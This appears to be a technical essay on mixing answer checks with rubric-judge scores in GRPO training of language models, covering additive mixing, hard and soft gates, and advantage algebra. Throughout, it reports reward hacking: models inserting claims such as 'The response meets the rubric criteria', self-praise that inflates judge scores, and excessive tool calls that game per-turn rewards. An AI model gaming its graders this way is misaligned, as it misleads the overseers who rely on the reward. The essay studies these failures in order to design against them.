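# Paying rubric-judge credit only for answers verified as correct

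## The two scores and how a training step uses them

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of many large language models. The model writes responses to a problem, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward responses more likely. In competition mathematics or programming, where the right result is known, a program can set the reward by testing the model's final answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For medical advice or open scientific questions, where no program can do that, a second language model can set the reward by grading the response against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

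Some training runs use both a correctness check and a rubric judge to score every response. The rule for combining the two scores determines whether a wrong answer that reads well can earn reward, and how much the model learns from problems it almost never solves.

### The answer check

The answer check marks a final answer right (c = 1) or wrong (c = 0). It may require an exact match, test two expressions for equivalence, or run code against unit tests. In mathematics, the difficulty is parsing, because the same value can be written in many ways. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoided this problem by rewriting questions so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form (k + √m)/n, the new question asked for k + m + n. Unit tests let more wrong answers through. In one run in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), 8.82%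 of the rewarded responses had passed the training tests but failed a stricter set.

### The rubric judge

The judge score q runs from 0 to 1. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave it the form that later rubric studies build on. Other groups were working with checklists at the same time, mostly to grade outputs or to prepare preference data; Gunjal and colleagues put the rubric score straight into the reward. Each problem has its own rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average, and each criterion has a weight. The judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per criterion, and then

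q = (total weight of the criteria the response meets) / (total weight of all criteria).

Dividing by the total makes scores comparable between problems with long and short rubrics. The answer check is a rubric with a single criterion, "the final answer is correct".

One of the paper's medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer is about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis all at once is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (apply the formula, recommend about 150 mEq), three important ones (explain the partial correction, show the steps, use the patient's data), one optional one and one pitfall to avoid. In the version of the method that adds up verdicts, each criterion has a weight of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.9,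 respectively, for a total of 5.3. Suppose a response applies the formula and uses the patient's data properly, but recommends the full 780 mEq, about five times the reference dose. If it meets only those two criteria, it still scores 1.7/5.3, or about 0.32, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

Papers compute the rubric score in different ways. Gunjal and colleagues also let the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall grade, which did better in their tests than the fixed sum. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract weight for each pitfall a response falls into and divide by the positive weights only, so a bad response can score below zero. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give credit for each pitfall avoided, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

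### Why a run would want both

The answer check passes a correct final answer even when the reasoning behind it is bad. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose training had rewarded only final answers. They sorted its solutions that had correct answers but faulty reasoning into six types. Examples include cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|. In another type, the "miracle step", the reasoning drifts and then the correct result appears with no derivation. These results may come from answers memorised in earlier training rather than from luck. When the researchers made the model answer without showing any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems,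 compared with 63% for the other types.

It is less clear how often right answers rest on faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25, but they had picked the 32 problems in this test because their small model's reasoning was faulty every time it answered them correctly. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, used a less selective sample of about 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model to DAPO's training problems. A language model graded each step and found at least one wrong step in 194 of the 388 solutions with a right answer. By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning, and wrong answers with valid reasoning, are extremely rare on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

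I think these findings can both hold.

MATH-500 is much easier for such models. The model that Xie and colleagues sampled solves 87% of it, compared with 39% of the DAPO problems in their sample. Also, one wrong step does not necessarily make a whole argument invalid. The case for adding a judge is therefore strongest on hard problems. On those problems, the check also discards good work, since 49.9% of the steps in the wrong-answer solutions were correct.

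A judge used alone fails in the other direction. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, the model's responses increasingly contained claims of meeting the rubric instead of work that met it. One response to a request to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a standard exercise in statistical physics, described a derivation it did not contain, included the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria", and got a judge score of 1.000. A phrase filter flagged 75.2% of that model's responses. When the same judge regraded these responses under an instruction to give no credit for claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In a second run, which began from a different kind of pre-training on a teacher model's outputs, the average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, so the failure is not inevitable.

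Cruder errors by the judge also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and common choice, gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8% on scientific ones, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. When a model was trained against GPT-4o-mini, its reward kept rising while its score from the stronger models levelled off. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on mathematics solutions written by people, describes judges as lenient towards any solution that takes a plausible course, including two cases in which the judge named the key error and still graded too high.

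When a judge rewards wrong answers, training can make a model keep giving them. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or abstain, using a judge that never saw the correct answer. At its default setting, the judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and training made the models settle on the wrong answers it had rewarded for individual questions. At a stricter setting, the judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and one model learned to abstain on 98% of the other such capitals it knew.

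A response with a wrong final answer and a high judge score is a persuasive wrong answer. An answer check, where one exists, can catch most of these if its result overrides the judge score in the reward.

### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which updates a model by comparing the rewards of its responses to the same problem. One training step works as follows.

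1. The current model writes a group of G responses to one problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64; DAPO and Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. The scoring procedure gives each response i a reward r_i.
3. The algorithm computes each response's advantage, its reward relative to the group:

   A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

4. The update raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in one round.

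The older method, PPO, needs a second network of similar size to estimate how good a response should be. GRPO uses the group mean as that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* used scores from a trained reward model in the formula, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes it with a 1-or-0 reward from an answer check.

Adding the same amount to all rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. DAPO, for example, scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, and the advantages are the same. For the same reason, a judge affects the advantages only if its scores differ within the group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a reward scales an execution score by a judge score, a judge that grades every response alike adds no ranking.

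Dividing by the standard deviation also makes rare outcomes count for more, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If 8 of 16 responses are right, each right one gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each.

If all rewards in a group are identical, every r_i equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so that they do not divide zero by zero.) The group then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, however much computation it took to produce. With the answer check as the only reward, this happens whenever the whole group fails or the whole group passes. For a problem with pass rate p, the probability that one sampled response is right, the chances are

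all wrong: (1 − p)^G; all right: p^G.

| Pass rate p | All wrong, G = 4 | All wrong, G = 16 | All wrong, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 65.6% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 6.3% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The all-right chances mirror these: at p = 0.90 and G = 16, 18.5% of groups are all right.

DAPO discards such groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. This keeps the batch useful but does little for the hardest problems, which *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out are the most likely to be dropped. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the average number of responses needed to get both a right and a wrong answer to one problem, 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is about 10 at p = 0.1 and about 100 at p = 0.01. Groups with identical rewards also occur outside mathematics. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to assess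 image quality, 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) had identical rewards. DAPO's resampling removed them all but lengthened each pass through the data from 0.81 to 1.13 hours.

### An example with four responses

The following invented numbers cover three problems, with four responses to each. In the mixed group, responses A and B are right and C and D are wrong. The last column shows the advantages when the answer check is the only reward.

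| Group | Answer check c | Judge score q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (A, B, C, D) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All right | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the mixed group, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the values are ±1. (This standard deviation uses a divisor of G, as Xie and colleagues do; software that uses G − 1 gives ±0.87.) The update reinforces A and B equally, although the judge rates A's solution far above B's. It pushes down C, the persuasive wrong answer with twice B's judge score, exactly as hard as the plainly bad D. The other two groups provide no learning signal, even though the judge scores in the all-wrong group range from 0.2 to 0.8.

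Each of the three combination rules brings q into the reward differently:

- Additive mixing sets the reward to (1 − w)c + wq, with a weight w between 0 and 1, so the judge score counts whether or not the answer is right.
- A hard gate pays the judge score only when c = 1, and nothing for it otherwise.
- Tie-breaking uses the judge score only to order responses that the answer check marks as equally right.

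## Adding the two scores: when a wrong answer gains

Additive mixing is the simplest of the three rules and a common default. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward for a reasoning task as a weighted sum of terms for the answer, the process, the format and so on. It advises that the answer term should usually dominate, because too much weight on process quality may reward plausible but false steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses an additive method from Zou and colleagues (2025) as a baseline. In that method, a model trained to grade individual steps, called a process reward model, grades each step of a solution, and the reward combines the average grade with the 1-or-0 result of the answer check.

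In the formula r = (1 − w)c + wq, the answer dominates when w is below 0.5. A wrong answer then can't score higher than a right one, but training can still reinforce a wrong answer.

### When a wrong answer outscores a right one

Suppose a right response has judge score q_R and a wrong one has q_W. Their rewards are 1 − w + wq_R and wq_W, so the wrong response scores higher when w(q_W − q_R) is greater than 1 − w. If d is the wrong answer's lead in judge score, q_W − q_R, the condition becomes

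w > 1/(1 + d).

The lead can't exceed 1, so a wrong answer can't overtake a right one if w is below 0.5. With a lead of 0.1, it overtakes only if w is above 0.91. In the earlier example's mixed group, C (wrong, q = 0.8) leads B (right, q = 0.4) by 0.4 and overtakes it if w is above 0.714. The advantages in that group change with w as follows.

| w | A (right, q = 0.9) | B (right, q = 0.4) | C (wrong, q = 0.8) | D (wrong, q = 0.2) |
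|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | +1.17 | +0.78 | −0.74 | −1.21 |
| 0.7 | +1.35 | +0.10 | +0.03 | −1.47 |
| 0.8 | +1.32 | −0.15 | +0.29 | −1.47 |

At w = 0.3 the rule does roughly what its users want, separating A from B and still pushing C down, though less than the answer check alone would. As w rises, C's advantage turns positive at about w = 0.69, slightly before C overtakes B, because the advantage compares C with the group mean rather than with B.

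Above w = 0.74, B's advantage is negative even though B is right. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever correctness is only one part of a composite reward. It can happen at a lower w if most of the group is right. Suppose w = 0.3 and a group of eight has six right responses with q = 0.9, one right response with q = 0.4 and one wrong response with q = 0.2. The right response with q = 0.4 gets an advantage of −0.06. That may be desirable if its reasoning is bad, but a good solution that the judge misread would get the same negative advantage.

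*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) may use a rubric weight far above the 0.5 bound. Alibaba's Qwen team trained models to predict what a computer environment, such as a terminal or a web page, would return after an agent's action. A judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the mean grade is multiplied by five to give a score from 5 to 25. A rule-based check gives 0 or 25. The team combines the two scores "at 9:1 (rubric:rule)". If that ratio applies within each response's reward, w is 0.9, and a wrong prediction earns more than a right one when its rubric score is more than about 2.8 points higher.

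But only a subset of the training data has a rule check, and the paper does not specify whether 9:1 is the weighting of two scores for the same response or the ratio of judge-scored to rule-scored data. If it is the ratio of data, each response would have only one score, so there would be no reversal, but the judge would be the only reward for most prompts. The ratio is therefore poor evidence about heavy judge weights. The team added the rule check because the model had learned to insert self-praise into its predictions, such as a statement that the operation had succeeded with every field correctly filled in, which raised its judge score without improving the predictions. The team also wrote a more specific judge prompt and added a filter that passed only the predicted output to the judge.

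### All-wrong groups: the weight cancels

If every response in a group is wrong, each reward is just wq_i. The group mean is w times the mean judge score, q̄, and the standard deviation is w times the standard deviation of the judge scores, σ_q. The advantage is then

A_i = w(q_i − q̄) / (wσ_q) = (q_i − q̄) / σ_q.

The weight w cancels out, so in the all-wrong group of the earlier example, with judge scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the advantages are +1.53, +0.22, −0.65 and −1.09 whether w is 0.9 or 0.001. The most persuasive wrong answer gets a stronger push than a right answer in an evenly split group scored by the answer check alone, where the right answer's advantage is +1. The tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator doesn't help in practice. If it is one millionth, a typical value, w would have to fall to a few millionths before the constant made much difference in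 this group.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this cancellation in training. The agents played ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. They also earned a small bonus for improving their predictions of the next observation, which a rule compared with the actual one. The bonus could total at most λ, its coefficient, over a whole game. Wang tried λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs, the advantages reached a similar size, about 7 to 9, and the final success rate was 1% or less. The advantages could grow this large because the software compared up to 200 individual steps in a group, not four whole games. The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of completing tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of training without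 the bonus.

This is one single-author preprint, and its bonus came from a rule, not a judge. The algebra applies to any added score, but other scores may not cause the collapse. Wang found that collapse occurred only when the bonus kept varying within groups and the agent could exploit it, and not always then. A judge that gives high scores to persuasive wrong answers can meet both conditions.

The cancellation can also occur when the bonus is too small to rank a wrong answer above a right one. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a model without reference answers by rewarding agreement with the group's most common answer. Responses that agreed scored 2 points more than those that did not, and a bonus based on the model's own token probabilities changed the rewards of the agreeing responses by at most 0.05. In a unanimous group, which may agree on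 a wrong answer, the bonus coefficient approximately cancels and the bonus supplies the whole signal.

The size of the judge's preferences matters as little as the size of w. If the four scores in the all-wrong group were 0.508, 0.505, 0.503 and 0.502, the advantages would be the same. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses the same amplification in recommendation models, where the reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. If one response matches an item that one person in 40 named and the rest match nothing, that response gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. Training diverged for one 3-billion-parameter model under this reward. A different model trained normally once the researchers controlled response length, and they describe the amplification as a worst case.

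### Mostly wrong groups

One right answer in a group restores some of w's influence but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose w = 0.3 and a group of eight responses has one right one with q = 0.4, one persuasive wrong one with q = 0.8, and six other wrong ones with q = 0.2.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, q = 0.4 | 0.82 | +2.57 |
| Persuasive wrong, q = 0.8 | 0.24 | +0.25 |
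| Each of six wrong, q = 0.2 | 0.06 | −0.47 |

The right answer scores far higher, as the 0.5 bound guarantees. The persuasive wrong answer still gains because the other six answers lower the mean reward to 0.18. With the answer check alone, it would have received −0.38.

In general, a wrong response with judge score q_W gets a positive advantage when

share of the group that is right < (w / (1 − w)) × (q_W − q̄).

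For a wrong response whose judge score is 0.5 above the group's mean, lowering w from 0.3 to 0.1 helps by reducing the limit from 21% to 5.6%. At w = 0.1, one right answer in a group of 16 (6.25%) is enough to give this response a negative advantage, but a group of 64 needs four. At w = 0.3, a group of 16 needs four and a group of eight needs two.

How often this matters depends on the problem's difficulty. At a pass rate of 0.1, 43% of groups of eight have no right answers and another 38% have exactly one. A run on hard problems with w = 0.3 can therefore reinforce persuasive wrong answers in most of its groups without ever ranking a wrong answer above a right one.

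### Changing the division

If we don't divide by the standard deviation, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. In an all-wrong group, this is w(q_i − q̄), so lowering w shrinks the advantage proportionally, as intended. The most persuasive response in the four-response example gets +0.105 at w = 0.3, instead of +1.53, and +0.0105 at w = 0.03. The only right answer in the group of eight gets +0.64 at w = 0.3.

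Removing the division does not change the signs, however, so every response that gained with it still gains, including the persuasive wrong answer in the mostly wrong group. If the model trains on the same problem many times and never solves it, these small updates all favour responses that the judge scores highly.

Removing the division also affects the rest of training, and the evidence on that is mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested it on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 0.85 accuracy without the division and 0.60 with it, while a 3-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way (0.84 and 0.86). But in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, dividing within each group helped a 2-billion-parameter model. That paper also considers dividing by the standard deviation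 of the whole batch, which avoids greatly magnifying tiny differences within a single group. However, if nearly every group in the batch contains only wrong answers, the batch's standard deviation also comes mostly from the judge's scores, and w largely cancels again.

*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. If w multiplies the judge's normalised score, w no longer cancels. At w = 0.3, the most persuasive answer in the all-wrong example gets 0.3 × 1.53, or +0.46. But with separate normalisation, reversals are no longer ruled out below w = 0.5. In the mixed group, C now overtakes B at w = 0.59 instead of 0.714, and the threshold can fall further in other groups. Suppose half of a group of 16 is right and every response has a judge score of 0.50, except for one wrong response with 0.52. Normalisation turns this lead of 0.02 into 4.13, while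 the gap between right and wrong becomes 2. The wrong response then overtakes all the right ones above w = 0.33, whereas ordinary addition would require w above 0.98.

A run can also discard all-wrong groups, as DAPO does. The filter must then use c, not the total reward, because the judge's scores make the total rewards differ. Wang found that discarding these groups only partly repaired training when the division stayed in place. Discarding them also gives up the main benefit of adding the scores.

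### The case for adding

Adding a judge score to the answer check gives partial credit. When every attempt in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from the answer check alone, even though Xie and colleagues found that failed attempts can contain many correct steps. The judge score can reinforce an attempt that sets the problem up properly and slips at the end, and discourage one that never gets started.

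Work on agents, which may take dozens of actions before they succeed or fail, relies on this idea. In *TRCA* (2026), the outcome-based part of the advantage is zero when all attempts fail, and rubric-based credit for individual steps becomes the main signal. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) switches to a coverage score when every attempt fails. It normalises that score before multiplying it by a coefficient, so the coefficient does not cancel out.

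Addition also reduces the penalty for right answers that the check misses, perhaps because it cannot parse their format. If response C in the mixed group were such an answer, adding the judge score at w = 0.3 would change its penalty from −1 to −0.74. But a persuasive wrong answer with the same judge score would get the same reduction. The argument for partial credit has the same weakness, because it depends on the judge ranking failed attempts by their progress rather than their presentation. In an all-wrong group, the answer check cannot correct that ranking because it does not distinguish between the responses.

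Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, provide evidence that a combination can work. They trained mathematics models with a process reward model and found that the usual method, which credits each step with the sum of the rewards that follow, made training collapse almost at once. The models learned to write high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem. Crediting a solution according to its worst step avoided this collapse, and adding 10% verifiable rewards to the process rewards reduced reward hacking further. Their best model used this mixture and averaged 53.3% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Their formula adds the two signals without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so it avoids the cancellation. It still needed a reliable check, because in some runs the check passed long, repetitive responses as correct, and these made training collapse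 within five updates.

### A run in which the judge score rose and the results fell

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, October 2026) shows both the benefit and the failure in one set of runs. Zhao, Cao and Hu trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to edit film trailers. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and kept 81 for evaluation, from six films not used in training. There were four types of task: choosing shots, putting them in order, setting where each shot starts and ends (the rough cut), and adding sound and transitions (the fine cut).

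Each finished edit received an outcome score from 0 to 1. A program computed it for the first two types, a program and a judge shared it for rough cuts, and a judge alone set it for fine cuts. The outcome score is therefore only a partial substitute for an answer check. A different judge model graded every turn of the agent's work as −1, 0 or +1. New, relevant information earned +1, so the agent could increase its reward by inspecting more footage. Zhao and colleagues normalised the two signals separately before adding them with a process-reward weight of 0.5, so the weight did not cancel.

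They compared three reward schemes over 50 updates: the outcome score alone, the sum with a fixed weight, and the sum with a decaying weight. The decaying weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20, then fell along a cubic curve to 0.0625 at update 25 and zero at update 30.

| Model | Choosing | Ordering | Rough cut | Fine cut | All tasks | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
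| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Decaying weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

(The 0.46 follows from the overall mean and the other three scores.)

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The trained agent made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for the agent trained on outcomes alone. Many of the rewarded actions were sensible individually, but the agent took so many that it often kept gathering evidence and never delivered an edit. It hit a limit on turns or text in 44.1% of its runs, compared with 0.3% for outcome-only training. On the shot-choosing tasks, it did worse than the untrained model and scored about the same as selecting every shot on offer (0.478).

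Gradually reducing the weight restored the scores. On the three shorter task types, the average was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. With single training runs, that difference is too small to count as a gain. On the fine cut, the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. These tasks took the outcome-only agent more than 60 turns on average, and the untrained agent's attempts mixed good and bad turns much more than on the other types. A single score for the whole attempt can't separate those turns, which may be why judging each turn helped there. But a judge also graded the fine cuts, and the evaluation included only 26 of them.

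The decaying run also had an advantage a new project would lack. It started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, and Zhao and colleagues chose the decay period after seeing when that run went wrong.

Wang also tried reducing the bonus coefficient during training, but the agents still collapsed. The coefficient was still about 0.068 when performance began to fall, and in all-wrong groups that was as harmful as 0.1 because Wang's software normalised the combined reward. The only schedule that avoided collapse withdrew the bonus early, while performance was still improving. If a run divides the summed reward by the group's standard deviation, a decay schedule has to bring w to zero before the judge's preferences dominate training.

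## Paying the judge's score only when the answer is right

A hard gate takes away the judge's influence on wrong answers. Its reward is

r = c(b + (1 − b)q),

where b, the base pay, is what a right answer earns even if its judge score is zero. A wrong answer has c = 0 and earns nothing, however well it reads.

With b = 0.6, the mixed group from the earlier example gets rewards of 0.96 for A, 0.76 for B and 0 for C and D. The advantages are +1.22 for A, +0.76 for B and −0.99 for C and D. C, the persuasive wrong answer, gets the same reward as D even though its judge score is four times as high. In the mostly wrong group of eight, every wrong answer now has an advantage of −0.38, whereas adding the judge's score at w = 0.3 gave the persuasive wrong answer +0.25. The rule's main drawback is that every answer in an all-wrong group gets zero, so the group provides no training signal.

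The gate also gives no reward to a right answer that the check can't parse, however high the judge's score. When the two scores are added instead, a high judge score can partly make up for the check's mistake.

### How much a right answer earns by itself

The base reward b determines how much the judge's score can separate correct answers from each other. The advantages in the mixed group change with b as follows.

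| b | A (right, q = 0.9) | B (right, q = 0.4) | C and D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.55 | +0.20 | −0.88 |
| 0.3 | +1.39 | +0.51 | −0.95 |
| 0.6 | +1.22 | +0.76 | −0.99 |
| 0.9 | +1.05 | +0.95 | −1.00 |

When the base b is 0, the reward is c times q, so a right answer with a judge score of zero gets the same reward as a wrong one. If b is positive, every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one.

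It doesn't keep every right answer's advantage positive, though. Take the group of eight from the discussion of addition, with six right responses at q = 0.9, one right response at q = 0.4 and one wrong response. With b = 0.6, the right response at q = 0.4 gets −0.17, because the six better-judged ones pull the group mean above its reward. In the worst case, one right response has q = 0 and all the other right ones have q = 1. Its advantage stays at or above zero only if

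b ≥ (n − 1)/(G − 1),

where n is the number of right responses in the group. A base of 0.6 is enough when up to five of eight responses are right. With seven of eight right, it takes 0.86.

The score for a wrong answer also affects how much the judge's score counts. If wrong answers score −1, as in DAPO, and right answers still score 0.6 + 0.4q, the advantages are the same as if wrong answers scored 0 and right answers scored 0.8 + 0.2q. The judge's score then has half the weight that the original formula suggests.

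### What stays outside the gate

Many runs also reward the format of a response, and they usually pay for it whether or not the answer is right. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, trained models to reason about images with the reward

r = 0.10f + 0.25c + 0.75cp(1 + 0.15k).

Here f is 1 if the response has the required layout of numbered steps, each with its own result, and a separate final answer. The process score p is the share of steps whose results match, in order, the results in a reference solution. The last term, k, is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the final answer. This reward computes p with simple matching rules instead of a judge, but the gate would work the same way with a judge score in place of p.

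Wrong answers can earn only the format term. When every answer in a group is wrong, that term can still determine the advantages, because its small weight cancels out when they are computed. If seven of eight wrong responses have the right layout, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the malformed one gets −2.65. This does little harm because a rule decides what counts as the right layout, and the term stops affecting the advantages once all responses comply. Putting a judge's clarity grade outside the gate would bring back the problem with addition. The safe candidates to reward outside the gate are therefore properties that a program can test and that the model soon satisfies every time.

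A right answer earns only 0.25 in this design, plus up to 0.86 for matching the reference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative derivation may get incomplete process credit. Suppose four of eight responses are right and match the reference fully, three are wrong, and one reaches the right answer by another route, with only the last of its four steps matching. If all eight have the right layout, the unusual solution gets an advantage of −0.29, whereas the answer check alone would have given it +0.77.

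### Checking before judging

Since a wrong answer earns nothing from the judge, a run can check the answer first and skip the judge call when it is wrong:

```
for each response in the group:
    c = answer_check(response)
    if c == 0:
        reward = 0                # no judge call
    else:
        q = judge(response)       # from 0 to 1
        reward = 0.6 + 0.4 * q
```

At a pass rate of 0.1 and a group size of 16, this takes 1.6 judge calls per group on average instead of 16.

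Some of those calls are also unnecessary. If only one response in a group is right, its advantage is √(G − 1) regardless of the judge's score. At the same pass rate, about 51% of groups have at most one right answer, so the judge affects the update in fewer than half of the groups.

*Rubrics*, a tutorial for OpenEnv, an open-source framework for building training environments, describes ready-made parts for this order of evaluation. `Gate` returns zero if a score is below a threshold and otherwise returns the score unchanged. `Sequential` runs its parts in order and stops at the first zero, so a judge placed later in the order never runs on a response that has already failed. `WeightedSum` computes a weighted average of several scores. A developer can build the rule above with a `Sequential` that first runs a `Gate` on the answer check, with a threshold of 1.0, and then a `WeightedSum` that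 gives the check a weight of 0.6 and the judge a weight of 0.4.

The threshold and the base reward are easy to get wrong. The tutorial's code example sets a threshold of 0.5 on the share of tests passed, then weights tests at 70% and style at 30%, so a program that fails half its tests can score 0.65. That may suit a task where partial solutions are useful, but it doesn't limit the judge's credit to correct answers. If the judge alone forms the last part of the sequence, a right answer with q = 0 scores zero, because there is no base reward for being correct.

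Checking first adds some time because the judge can't run until the tests finish, whereas `WeightedSum` can run slow parts concurrently. It also leaves wrong answers without judge scores, so a team that wants to know how many are persuasive has to judge a sample of them separately and keep those scores out of the reward.

### Soft gates

A soft gate replaces c with a degree of correctness s between 0 and 1:

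r = s(b + (1 − b)q).

For code, s can be the share of tests passed. A program that passes some tests then earns more than one that passes none, so the model can still learn from a group in which no program is fully correct. But the gate no longer guarantees that a correct program earns more than an incorrect one. With b = 0.6, a program that passes nine of ten tests and has q = 0.9 earns 0.86, while a fully correct program with q = 0.4 earns 0.76. To rule this out, b must be at least as high as the best incomplete pass share, which is 0.9 with ten tests and 0.99 with a hundred. The judge's score then has very little effect on how much correct programs earn.

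The judge's score can also have its full effect when answers are only partly correct. If four programs each pass five of ten tests, the factor s is the same for all of them and cancels, so the judge alone sets their advantages, as it does in an all-wrong group when its score is added to the correctness reward.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, uses a soft gate for an agent that answers questions by searching. The F1 score measures correctness as the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference. Four behaviour terms reward answers supported by the retrieved passages and penalise the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Rules compute these four terms from the transcript, without a judge.

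Verma first added the five terms. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that responses were hitting the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse came back. The replacement reward is

r = F1 + F1·σ(F1) × (behaviour terms),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function. The last column below divides each gate value by the value at F1 = 1.

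| F1 | Gate value F1·σ(F1) | Share of the full value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 64% |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 100% |

The sigmoid rises only from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1, so the gate is close to a plain multiplication by F1.

Verma argues that a 0-or-1 gate gives no credit to an answer that is nearly right, and that the gate's jump from 0 to 1 makes updates unstable. Partial credit makes sense for names and phrases, where an answer that partly matches the reference can be partly right, but not for integers. The jump matters less than Verma suggests, because GRPO only compares rewards within a group and never differentiates them, and the answer check alone already jumps from 0 to 1.

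The penalties are inside this gate, so they disappear when F1 is zero, and a wrong answer after twenty repeated searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. If the penalties were outside the gate, they would be the only signal in an all-wrong group, and the response that gave up soonest would score best. Verma also warns that the gate needs a correctness score that is above zero on a fair share of attempts. Otherwise the behaviour terms never count.

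### Reducing the judge's weight when it favours wrong answers

Another approach keeps addition but tests the judge against the answer check in every group. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. A separate 3-billion-parameter model grades its reasoning from 0 to 1 without regard to the final answer. Their method, Trust-GRPO, compares the mean grade of the right responses, μ_c, with the mean grade of the wrong ones, μ_w, and sets a trust weight:

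γ = 1 if μ_c ≥ μ_w, and γ = e^(μ_c − μ_w) otherwise.

The reward is the outcome score plus γ·α·e^(−t/T)·q, where α sets the overall weight of the judge, t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps.

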